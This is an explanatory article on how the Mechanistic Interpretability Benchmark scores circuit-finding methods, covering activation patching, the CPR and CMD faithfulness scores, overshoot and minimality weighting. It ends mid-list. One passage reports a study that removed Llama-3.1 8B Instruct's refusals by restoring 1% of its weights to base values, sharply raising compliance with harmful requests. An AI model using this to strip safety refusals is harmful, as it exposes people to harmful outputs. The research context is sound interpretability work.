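# What leaderboards for interpretability methods reward and what they miss

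## Circuits, causal variables and the benchmark that ranks methods for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Much of the work uses small, artificial tasks with one right answer, because these make the effect of each part easy to measure. In the best-known task, indirect object identification, a language model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Even small models usually get this right, and researchers try to find the parts of the model responsible. Since 2025, a public benchmark called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has ranked methods for finding them.

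### Components, circuits and interventions

Language models of this kind process a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer's components are several attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each word separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters, has 144 attention heads. Every component adds its output to a running vector, and components in later layers take that vector as their input, so an early component can affect almost any later one. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score, or logit, for every word it could produce next.

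A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the edges between them, proposed as the cause of a behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed the most famous one in 2023, for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It has 26 attention heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). In Wang's account, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the answer.

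Testing an account like this requires a measure of behaviour and a way of interfering with the model. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It registers a component that weakens the model's preference for "Mary" without overturning it, which a count of right answers would miss. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *Matryoshka attribution*, but criticise other aspects of how MIB uses the measure.

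The interference starts from a counterfactual input, a changed version of the prompt that usually calls for a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a sentence of the same length in which the apple goes to John. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put a third name there instead, so that neither Mary nor John occurs twice and the sentence no longer favours either name. Both versions change little besides the information that decides the answer.

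To ablate a component is to replace its activation (the numbers it outputs) so that it no longer carries its normal information. The replacement can be zero, or the component's average over many prompts, or the value the component takes on the counterfactual input. Researchers call the use of a value from another input activation patching. They run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the activations. Then they run it on the original prompt, overwrite one head's activation with the stored one, and let everything downstream recompute. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the untouched run and 1 after the overwrite. The head's effect is then 3. In symbols, with *a* for the original prompt, *a′* for the counterfactual, *M* for the patched component or set of components and *Y* for the logit difference:

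effect of *M* = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*))

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, restoring *M* to its original value in a run on the counterfactual prompt and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" comes back. This tests whether *M* is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching counterfactual values into the original run tests whether it is necessary. Researchers can patch a single edge in the same way by changing only what one component passes to one other component.

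A known weakness of patching components one at a time is that a component's apparent importance depends partly on whether other components can compensate for it. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that take over when the main name movers stop working, so patching the main heads changes the output very little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the main group had an effect of only 0.14 under ordinary patching, against 0.74 for the backups. When they also held samples of the downstream components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the main group's effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

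Researchers test a whole circuit by letting its components compute normally and patching everything outside it with counterfactual values. The circuit is considered faithful if its logit difference stays close to the full model's. MIB makes this comparison for circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two scores. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task strongly, while CMD penalises any departure from the full model.

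### Methods for finding circuits and causal variables

Most methods for finding circuits score every component or edge by importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. They differ mainly in how they compute the scores.

Exact activation patching measures each effect directly, but requires a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. This is feasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. It takes a lot of compute for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, and even more for edges, which far outnumber components.

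Attribution methods estimate the same effects from gradients, that is, from how steeply the logit difference rises or falls as an activation changes. In its simplest form the estimate is a product:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterfactual) × gradient of the logit difference

The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the method to edges. The estimate assumes that the model's response is linear, so it can be badly wrong where the response curves. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual and the original.

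Learned masks turn the search for a circuit into a training problem. Each component or edge gets an adjustable weight between 0, where it takes its ablated value, and 1, where it computes normally. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the behaviour while switching off as much of the model as possible. Arora and colleagues, whose own method belongs to this family, describe earlier masks as unstable in training and laborious to tune. The information flow routes method instead works backwards from the model's output, keeping at each step the connections that contribute most to the vector they feed.

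A circuit specifies which components of a model perform a task, but not what information they carry. Methods for locating causal variables address that gap. They start from a human-written account of how someone could solve the task and look for the quantities in that account inside the model. For addition, one such quantity is the carried digit. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one because the units sum to 11, while adding 13 and 25 requires no carrying. If part of the model's activations holds the carried digit, then transplanting that part from a run on 13 plus 25 into a run on 27 plus 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. MIB scores a proposed location by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps that change the output as the account predicts.

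It is hard to identify which part of the activations to transplant. A hidden vector, the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one word, can have thousands of entries, and the carried digit may be spread over many of them. A featurizer maps the vector to new coordinates, in the hope that the variable will occupy only a few. The mapping has to be invertible because the experimenter must swap the chosen coordinates and then convert the result back into a vector the model can continue from.

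Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a linear featurizer, in effect a rotation of the vector, to maximise agreement with the human-written account. Principal component analysis uses the directions along which the activations vary most and does not require an account. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), also trained without labels, split each vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A learned mask can then select features from any such set of coordinates, or from the vector's original entries. The simplest baseline swaps the full vector.

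Both lines of research rely on patching from a counterfactual input, but they differ in how much the researcher supplies beforehand. A circuit method needs pairs of prompts and a measure of the output. A method for causal variables also needs a hypothesis about the intermediate steps, so its score reflects the quality of both the hypothesis and the featurizer.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

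Before MIB, researchers commonly tested new methods on tasks and metrics of their own choosing, so two papers could each report an improvement without showing which method was better. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argued for a shared benchmark because methods were multiplying quickly and there was no stable standard for telling which were real advances over earlier ones. They concluded from their first results that the field had made real progress.

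Shared data and metrics make scores comparable, but they don't establish that the scores measure the right thing, because every benchmark builds in a choice of what to reward. Mueller and colleagues describe MIB as favouring methods that recover the relevant causal pathways or causal variables "precisely and concisely". Its two leaderboards cover circuit localization and causal variable localization. Neither tests whether a person can explain what the located parts do. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, human analysts still do most of that explaining.

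Both tracks share four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose indirect object identification and arithmetic because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because they had received less study. One of these is a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. The question contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only needs to match the answer to its letter. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a harder version. The causal variable track adds RAVEL, a dataset of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

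The benchmark uses four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B (B stands for billion parameters). All four date from 2024 or earlier. For the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues added a fifth, an InterpBench model that they trained to contain a known circuit. They concentrated on pairs of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, since a model that mostly fails at a task has little mechanism to find. The circuit track has twelve such pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. Six of them use Llama and one uses GPT-2 small. The table gives the number of examples in each dataset, as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who organised a contest on the benchmark that year.

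| Task | Models in the circuit track | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | all four | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | Llama | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Llama | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC (easy) | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
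| ARC (challenge) | Llama | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL | causal variable track only | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 (one test figure) | |

Entrants discover circuits or train featurizers on the training split, tune settings on the validation split, and can check their progress on the public test split. The leaderboard scores come from a private split that only the organisers can see. For indirect object identification, the private split contains names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test, which guards against methods that have only adapted to particular words. The multiple-choice task is much smaller than the others, and its private split has only fifty questions, which is little evidence for ranking two methods with similar scores.

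Entrants upload results, and the organisers run the evaluation. For the circuit track, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) allows two formats for each pair of model and task. The first is a single file with an importance score for every component or edge, from which the organisers build circuits of different sizes by taking the highest-scoring ones. The second is a set of nine finished circuits, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. An entry in the causal variable track consists of a trained featurizer, its inverse, the indices of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, and code specifying which words to intervene at. Each entrant may submit twice a week, which slows trial and error against the hidden data. The circuit track accepts partial entries, so a method can appear on the leaderboard with most of its cells empty.

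The contest behind these rules was the first organised test of the benchmark by outsiders. BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing neural networks for language, ran it between May and August 2025 as a shared task, meaning an open competition on common data. Four of its eight organisers had also co-written the MIB paper. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and a fourth team entered two for causal variables. Arad and colleagues list five circuit methods in their results. One has scores in nine of the eleven columns for ordinary models (they average addition and subtraction), and the other four have scores in three each. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory or computing time may explain the gaps. Because most entrants skipped most of the larger models, the ranking gives little evidence of how their methods would compare on those models.

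The leaderboard stayed open after the contest, and its design has changed little since. In September 2026 Arora and colleagues, whose learned-mask method had taken first place for circuits, described it as having the same four language models, the same twelve pairs and a test set that was still secret. They also tested on MIB+, their own extension with eight more tasks and finer units such as single neurons, which is not part of the official leaderboard. Vaidyanathan and colleagues were still using the circuit track's public test split in October. Instead of a second MIB contest, the BlackboxNLP workshop (2026) announced a Reproducibility Challenge and invited participants to recheck published interpretability results against stronger baselines, on other models and tasks, and with other measures of success.

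## Faithfulness: matching the model's behaviour or exceeding it

A faithful circuit should match the full model, but a circuit can score higher than the model under MIB's faithfulness formula. CPR, one of the benchmark's two circuit scores, rewards methods that find such circuits.

### The formula

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness *f* of a circuit *C* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

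where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. To measure *m*(*C*), the evaluation patches everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, and to measure *m*(∅) it patches every component. The denominator is the distance between a model with no information about the original prompt and the intact model, and *f* is the share of that distance the circuit covers. At 0 the circuit recovers none of the model's preference. At 1 its preference is exactly as strong as the model's. Some earlier work used the plain difference between circuit and model, but Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio because it gives 0 and 1 these fixed meanings.

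An invented example shows how *f* can exceed 1. Suppose three attention heads determine whether a model answers "Mary" or "John", and their effects add up. Two heads promote "Mary" by 3 each, and the third suppresses it by 2, so the full model's logit difference is 4. On the counterfactual prompt, where the right answer is "John", every effect changes sign, so the logit difference is −4. The denominator of *f* is 4 − (−4) = 8.

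| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 − 3 + 2 = −4 | 0 |
| One promoting head | 3 − 3 + 2 = 2 | (2 + 4) / 8 = 0.75 |
| Both promoting heads | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) / 8 = 1.5 |
| All three | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | (4 + 4) / 8 = 1 |

The circuit with both promoting heads prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, because a counterfactual value of +2 replaces the suppressing head's normal contribution of −2. Faithfulness above 1 is called overshoot. Wang and colleagues found similar suppressing heads in GPT-2 small. These "negative name movers" lower the score of the name that the other heads copy.

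Averaging over prompts can also push faithfulness above 1. Arora and colleagues write the benchmark's formula as an average of each prompt's ratio, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in their own experiments, divide the average numerator by the average denominator. Suppose the circuit recovers 6 out of 8 on one prompt and 1 out of 0.5 on another. The average of the ratios is (0.75 + 2) / 2, or about 1.4, but the ratio of the averages is 7 / 8.5, or about 0.8. When ratios are averaged, a few prompts with small denominators, where the model hardly has a preference, can push the result above 1.

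### Two aims and two scores

Mueller and colleagues observed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model perform a task. Others wanted every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt performance. Many studies mixed the two, for example by searching for all influential components and then scoring the result on performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid, so they gave each its own score:

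CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *C*ₖ is the circuit a method proposes when it may use a share *k* of the model's edges. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the horizontal line at 1, and zero is best. In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. These choices determine how much small circuits count towards the scores.

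A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A random ranking of edges gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Arora and colleagues explain that getting the 0.25 takes almost no skill in ranking edges, because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 at half the edges to 1 when the "circuit" is the whole model.

### The first results

Mueller and colleagues ran the main methods on as many combinations of model and task as they could. EAP-IG-inputs had the best average CPR and CMD. This variant of EAP-IG blends the original and counterfactual prompts only at the model's input, and the network computes everything downstream. Its CPR ranged from 0.98 to 3.20, and its CMD from less than 0.01 to 0.22.

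EAP-IG-inputs leads only narrowly on CMD. EAP-IG-activations, a slower variant that does the blending separately at each layer, matched or beat it in eight of eleven columns. The variant's average was worse mainly because of the science questions with Llama, where it scored 0.30 and 0.37 against 0.11 and 0.22. CMD scores were mostly close on the public and private test sets, but several CPR scores were not. On the multiple-choice task, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs fell from 1.64 on the public set to 1.05 on the private one for Gemma, but rose from 1.16 to 1.61 for Qwen. On the harder science questions, its CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31, while its CMD stayed at 0.22.

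Exact activation patching of edges did not always score best, although it measures the effects that the other methods only estimate. On indirect object identification, it had the best CPR for GPT-2 small (2.30), but its CMD for Qwen was much worse than that of EAP-IG-inputs (0.49 against 0.02). Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may be a poor guide to the effect of changing many edges together.

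The choice of ablation made a large difference. When ordinary EAP searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with average values and 0.30 with "optimal" values, which are fixed replacements trained to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result, partly because the evaluation always uses counterfactual values, so a search that also uses them resembles the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that counterfactual ablation finds better circuits in general. The advantage is also less consistent on CPR. For Qwen on the same task, counterfactual EAP scored 0.26, no better than random, while the other two versions scored about 0.7.

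Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments with zeros in place of counterfactual values, in both the search and the test, to see how much the results depended on the evaluation. Their own method still did well, but several gradient-based methods that had been strong under counterfactual ablation did much worse, so a ranking under one kind of ablation may not hold under another.

### How overshoot separates the two scores

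Researchers had seen overshoot before MIB. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for the indirect object task with a logit difference of 3.62, against 3.55 for the whole of GPT-2, under a heading that describes such circuits as outperforming or matching the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that at first invite a wrong reading, reports a more extreme case. The circuit's faithfulness was 3.48 for one type of sentence and only 0.20 for another. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) holds that interpretability should look for circuits that replicate the full model, even if other circuits perform the task better.

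CPR gives higher scores to circuits that perform better. The logit difference has no upper limit, so neither does CPR, and a method can raise its score by leaving out components that hurt the model's performance. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) is a learned-mask method that trains circuits to reproduce the model's output. In the baseline results for indirect object identification, its CPR was 0.97 for GPT-2 small and 0.98 for Qwen, close to the score for perfect agreement. EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.85 and 1.63 on the same two models. A method that matched the model perfectly at every size would have scored below EAP-IG-inputs on CPR in nine of the eleven columns.

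A high CPR also puts a lower limit on CMD. The absolute value of an integral can never exceed the integral of the absolute value, so for any one family of circuits

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k* ≥ |∫₀¹ (1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)) d*k*| = |1 − CPR|

The two sides are equal only if the curve never crosses the line at 1. The benchmark's ten-point approximation satisfies the same inequality to within about a thousandth, because its smallest circuit has 0.1% of the edges. The table applies the inequality to the public-test scores that Mueller and colleagues report for EAP-IG-inputs.

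| Task and model | CPR | Lowest possible CMD for the same circuits | Reported CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 3.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 1.64 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
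| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| ARC (easy), Llama | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The CPR and CMD columns must describe different circuits, because in all seven rows where CPR is above 1.1, the reported CMD is lower than a circuit with that CPR could have. For Gemma on the indirect object task, the reported CMD is 0.04, but the minimum possible is 2.20.

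The appendix to the MIB paper confirms this. EAP-IG-inputs gives each edge an importance score, which is positive if the edge promotes the right answer and negative if it works against that answer. Mueller and colleagues kept the edges with the highest scores to compute CPR and those with the largest absolute scores to compute CMD.

Suppose the example with three heads also had 97 idle heads, which have no effect on the answer. Ranking by value puts the suppressing head last, so every circuit with between 2 and 99 heads has a faithfulness of 1.5. CPR is then close to 1.5 and CMD close to 0.5. Ranking by magnitude puts the suppressing head third, so every circuit with at least three heads has a faithfulness of 1. CPR is then close to 1 and CMD close to 0. Both rankings come from the same importance scores. So when EAP-IG-inputs leads on both CPR and CMD, this shows that its importance scores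 are useful for both purposes, but not that it found circuits that both perform strongly and match the model closely.

A low CMD is also imperfect evidence that a circuit matches the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov point out that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a circuit omits one head that promotes the answer and another that suppresses it equally, the two omissions cancel and *f* stays at 1. Errors can also cancel across prompts if the circuit is overconfident on some and underconfident on others.

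*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter, prompt-by-prompt comparison that checks whether the circuit and the model pick the same answer from a set of candidates. It reports the agreement rate separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Overshoot would do the most harm in the second group. Llama answers about a fifth of the harder science questions incorrectly, and a circuit without the components that cause those mistakes may perform better but be a less accurate explanation of the model.

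### Training directly for the score

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution, the method at the top of the circuit leaderboard, shows how far CPR can rise. It learns a score for every edge (or component). At each training step it draws a random budget, say 300 edges, and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 300. An edge with a weight of 0.7 passes on 70% of its normal value and 30% of its counterfactual value. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the logit difference. This produces a single ranking in which each smaller circuit sits inside the next larger one, like Russian dolls. Unlike earlier learned masks, Matryoshka Attribution doesn't need a separate penalty to keep circuits small.

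This objective is almost the same as CPR. Every budget is equally likely, so the average logit difference over training corresponds to the area under the faithfulness curve. The main difference is that training uses partial weights while the benchmark includes or excludes each edge completely.

On the private test set, the method has an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and its lead ranges from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. By the inequality, circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, about six times worse than a random ranking of edges. The leaderboard partly accounts for such extreme values by showing, alongside the plain average, a second summary that first maps each result to a range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function. Raising a result's CPR from 1 to 3.2 adds 0.23 to its transformed score, while raising it from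 3.2 to 10 adds only 0.04.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset poor results at others in the average, and they object to how CPR weighs small circuits. They therefore report a second measure, Compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over sizes with more weight on small circuits. Once the right answer ranks higher, a larger margin does not raise the score.

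The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. On MIB's validation data, Matryoshka's edge circuits have an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, but they choose the right answer less often, with a Compactness of 0.83 compared with 0.93. A version of Matryoshka that draws small budgets more often closes nearly all of the Compactness gap and still has a CPR of 6.29.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues varied only the training objective. They applied the same method to whole components on ten tasks, training it to maximise the logit difference, to match the model's output probabilities, or to minimise CMD. Average CPR was 1.67 with the first objective, 0.98 with the second and 0.96 with the third, while compactness was 0.52 each time. Much of the method's CPR therefore depends on the training objective, and a user who wants circuits that match the model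 can train for that. The experiment doesn't establish how closely the retrained circuits match, since a CPR near 1 can result from overshoot at some sizes and shortfalls at others.

### A comparison with JuntaLearner

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner. During training, Matryoshka keeps a set of components and patches everything else, as MIB's evaluation does, while JuntaLearner patches the set itself and looks for the sets whose patching most weakens the model's preference. JuntaLearner starts with large sets to detect heads that compensate for one another, then moves to smaller ones to identify which members matter. It can also hold downstream components at their normal values.

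They ran JuntaLearner once on each of the twelve combinations in MIB, without tuning it for each task, and compared its circuits with the Matryoshka circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. Both sets consisted of whole components rather than edges. Matryoshka did better on CPR, but JuntaLearner did better on CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka, out of a possible 12. Based on the baselines that Mueller and colleagues published, a random ranking of edges would total a little over 3.

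Vaidyanathan and colleagues then split the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1. Most of Matryoshka's lead on CPR came from the part above 1. The figure of 1.0 may be too favourable, because Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.06 for component-level circuits on the test data, which would imply an average CMD of at least 1.06 and a negative total. Either the released circuits overshoot less than those used for the published average, or the two papers computed their totals differently.

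Overshoot doesn't account for all of Matryoshka's lead over JuntaLearner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own measure, the circuit recognition score, counts any faithfulness above 1 as exactly 1 and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka also beat JuntaLearner on this measure in MIB, because its circuits recovered the model's preference at smaller sizes. In a separate set of fifteen combinations, using attention heads only, the two were nearly level. Matryoshka averaged 0.58, while JuntaLearner averaged 0.59 with one configuration per model and 0.61 with settings chosen for each task. Exact activation patching of single heads also scored 0.59.

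JuntaLearner did better on measures of how much damage a circuit's removal causes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this pattern to training, since each method does best on the test that resembles its own objective. Their comparison is limited because they developed one of the two methods and each MIB result comes from a single training run. It also judges Matryoshka's circuits on CMD, although Arora and colleagues had optimised them for performance and not for a low CMD.

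### The case for CPR

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that encourage a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind it. Someone who wants to weaken a behaviour needs to know which components promote it. If the list also includes components that suppress the behaviour, removing those would make it stronger. CPR suits this purpose because it rewards methods for separating the two kinds.

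Some evidence suggests that the separation is useful even when overshoot earns no credit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the value and by the magnitude of the same importance scores, then computed the capped faithfulness score for each ranking. Ranking by value scored higher than ranking by magnitude, both for exact patching (0.59 against 0.50) and for EAP (0.53 against 0.43). Keeping suppressing heads out of the small circuits helped those circuits match the model's performance with fewer heads.

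The size of the overshoot is harder to defend. On the indirect object task with GPT-2 small, Arora and colleagues report a validation CPR of 1.83 when Matryoshka Attribution selects whole components and 10.59 when it selects edges. GPT-2's own preference for the right name is the same in both cases, but selecting edges gives the method more freedom, because a component can then receive normal information from some sources and counterfactual information from others. A preference roughly ten times as strong as the model's probably reflects that freedom more than how strongly the chosen edges promote the answer when the model runs normally.

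Arora and colleagues also used the method to change a model's behaviour, and tested the result on the model's actual answers. They compared Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses many harmful requests, with the base model it was trained from, and searched for the weight changes that produce refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values raised the model's score for complying with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 on the StrongREJECT test, while its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. For this task they replaced the logit difference with ratings from a model that judged the answers. The result therefore supports searching for components that promote a behaviour, but it doesn't show that a higher CPR would have predicted the success.

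## Minimality: how much a smaller circuit is worth

A full model always reproduces its own behaviour, so a "circuit" that contains every edge is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Researchers therefore also ask for minimality, meaning that a circuit should contain nothing it does not need. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2023 circuit for indirect object identification. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution, and required that removing the head as well noticeably change the logit difference. Removing one head at a time would have been a poor test because GPT-2's backup heads can compensate for a missing name mover.

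Their test judges one finished circuit, but MIB ranks methods, and most methods can produce a circuit of any size. Mueller and colleagues argue that the faithfulness of a single circuit is not enough to judge the method that found it, so CPR and CMD are areas computed from faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Neither score checks whether each part of a circuit is necessary. They reward minimality only if a method's circuits become faithful at smaller sizes, and the reward depends on how the benchmark counts and weights those sizes.

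### Counting edges

Some methods select edges, some select whole components, and others select single neurons, the individual numbers in a component's output. To compare them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's size as a weighted edge count:

|*C*| = Σ |*N*ᵤ(*C*)| / |*N*ᵤ|, summed over all edges (*u*, *v*) in *C*

Here *N*ᵤ is the set of neurons in the component *u* where the edge starts, and *N*ᵤ(*C*) is the set of those neurons that the circuit keeps. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of these neurons and as 0.5 if it keeps half. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges.

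Under this rule, including a single component can add hundreds of edges to a circuit's count. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, each attention head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value), and every component in an earlier layer has an edge to each of them. Together with the edges into the MLPs and the final output, this gives 32,491 edges. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and a head in the last layer has 2. The average across heads is about 205.

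At MIB's smallest size, a circuit for GPT-2 small can have at most 32 edges. A method that selects edges can choose any 32, but a method that selects whole heads can't include any head outside the last layer. At 1%, or 324 edges, it still can't include any from the first three layers. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. If they had an average number of connections, they would count as about 5,300 edges, or 16% of the model, though the figure would be lower for a circuit made up mostly of late heads.

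Edge-level circuits outperform component-level circuits in MIB's first results, and the counting rule probably explains part of the difference. The rest may be a real gain in precision, because an edge method can keep a head's one useful connection and patch the others. The rule is a reasonable measure of how much of the model still runs normally, since a component that the circuit keeps whole sends its normal output everywhere downstream. But it is a poor measure of how hard a circuit is to describe, because 5,300 edges take far more space to list than 26 heads.

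### The weight of each size

The benchmark's choice of axis matters even more. The arithmetic below follows from the published definition, but I have not checked it against the evaluation code.

CPR and CMD measure circuit size on a linear scale, so half of the scale covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only about 1% covers circuits with less than 1% of them. The benchmark joins its ten measurements with straight lines, which makes each area a weighted sum of ten values. Each measurement's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours on the axis. The first and last measurements have only one neighbour, so their weight is half the distance to it.

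| Circuit size | Maximum edges in GPT-2 small | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 324 | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 649 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1,624 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 |

The circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together receive 60% of the weight. Another 25% goes to the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition, so every method scores the same on it.

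The weight on the full model explains the scores of a random ranking. If the ranking recovers nothing at any size up to 50%, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75, close to the published baseline. This match is also evidence that the axis is linear. On a logarithmic axis over the same range, where each tenfold increase in size takes up equal space, the same ranking would have a CPR of 0.05 and a CMD of 0.95.

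Now compare two better methods. One matches the model exactly from the smallest size upwards. The other recovers nothing at the first four sizes and matches the model exactly from 2% upwards. The first has a CMD of 0, and the second has

0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.0075 = 0.014

In GPT-2 small, the first method needs 32 edges and the second may need as many as 649, yet their scores differ by only 0.014. A method would lose as much by falling 3.5% short of the model at the 50% size and matching it at every other size. On CPR, the second method could close this gap by exceeding the model by 3.5% at the 50% size.

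A difference of 0.014 can still affect a ranking on indirect object identification, where the best CMD scores are very close together, but it hardly matters on the harder science questions. A method can have a very good CMD even if its small circuits are useless. EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.03 for GPT-2 small, and a method would get the same score if it recovered nothing with 649 edges and matched the model perfectly with 1,624.

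Circuits small enough for a person to read count for little in the score. A person could study 32 connections one by one, but several hundred would already be difficult, and all the sizes up to 1% together carry only 1.4% of the weight. The problem is worse in larger models. Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges, counted in the same way, so MIB's smallest size allows about 1,600. The leaderboard code on Hugging Face sorts entries by their average score and gives no separate credit for compact circuits, so a high rank mostly reflects performance on circuits that are too large to read edge by edge.

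AutoCircuit, another software library for finding circuits, has an *Area under curve* function with an option for a logarithmic size axis, on which the difference between the two methods above would be 0.38. But a logarithmic axis has no natural starting point. Starting at 0.01% would give a quarter of the weight to circuits smaller than 0.1%, which have between 3 and 32 edges in GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues' Compactness score also favours small circuits, but it ignores overshoot too, so the size axis may not be the main reason it ranks some methods differently from CPR.

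### Four grades of minimality

A score based on area can't establish that a circuit is minimal in the older sense. A circuit made from the top 20% of a ranking can contain thousands of idle edges, which lower the score only by taking places from useful ones. Because the 2025 BlackboxNLP contest set only an upper limit for each size, a team that submitted finished circuits could leave idle edges out by submitting a small circuit again in the larger slots.

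The older demand that every part of a circuit be necessary is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, all of which assume a fixed test that a circuit either passes or fails, such as staying within a given distance of the model's output.

- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
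- A locally minimal circuit becomes unfaithful if any single component is removed.
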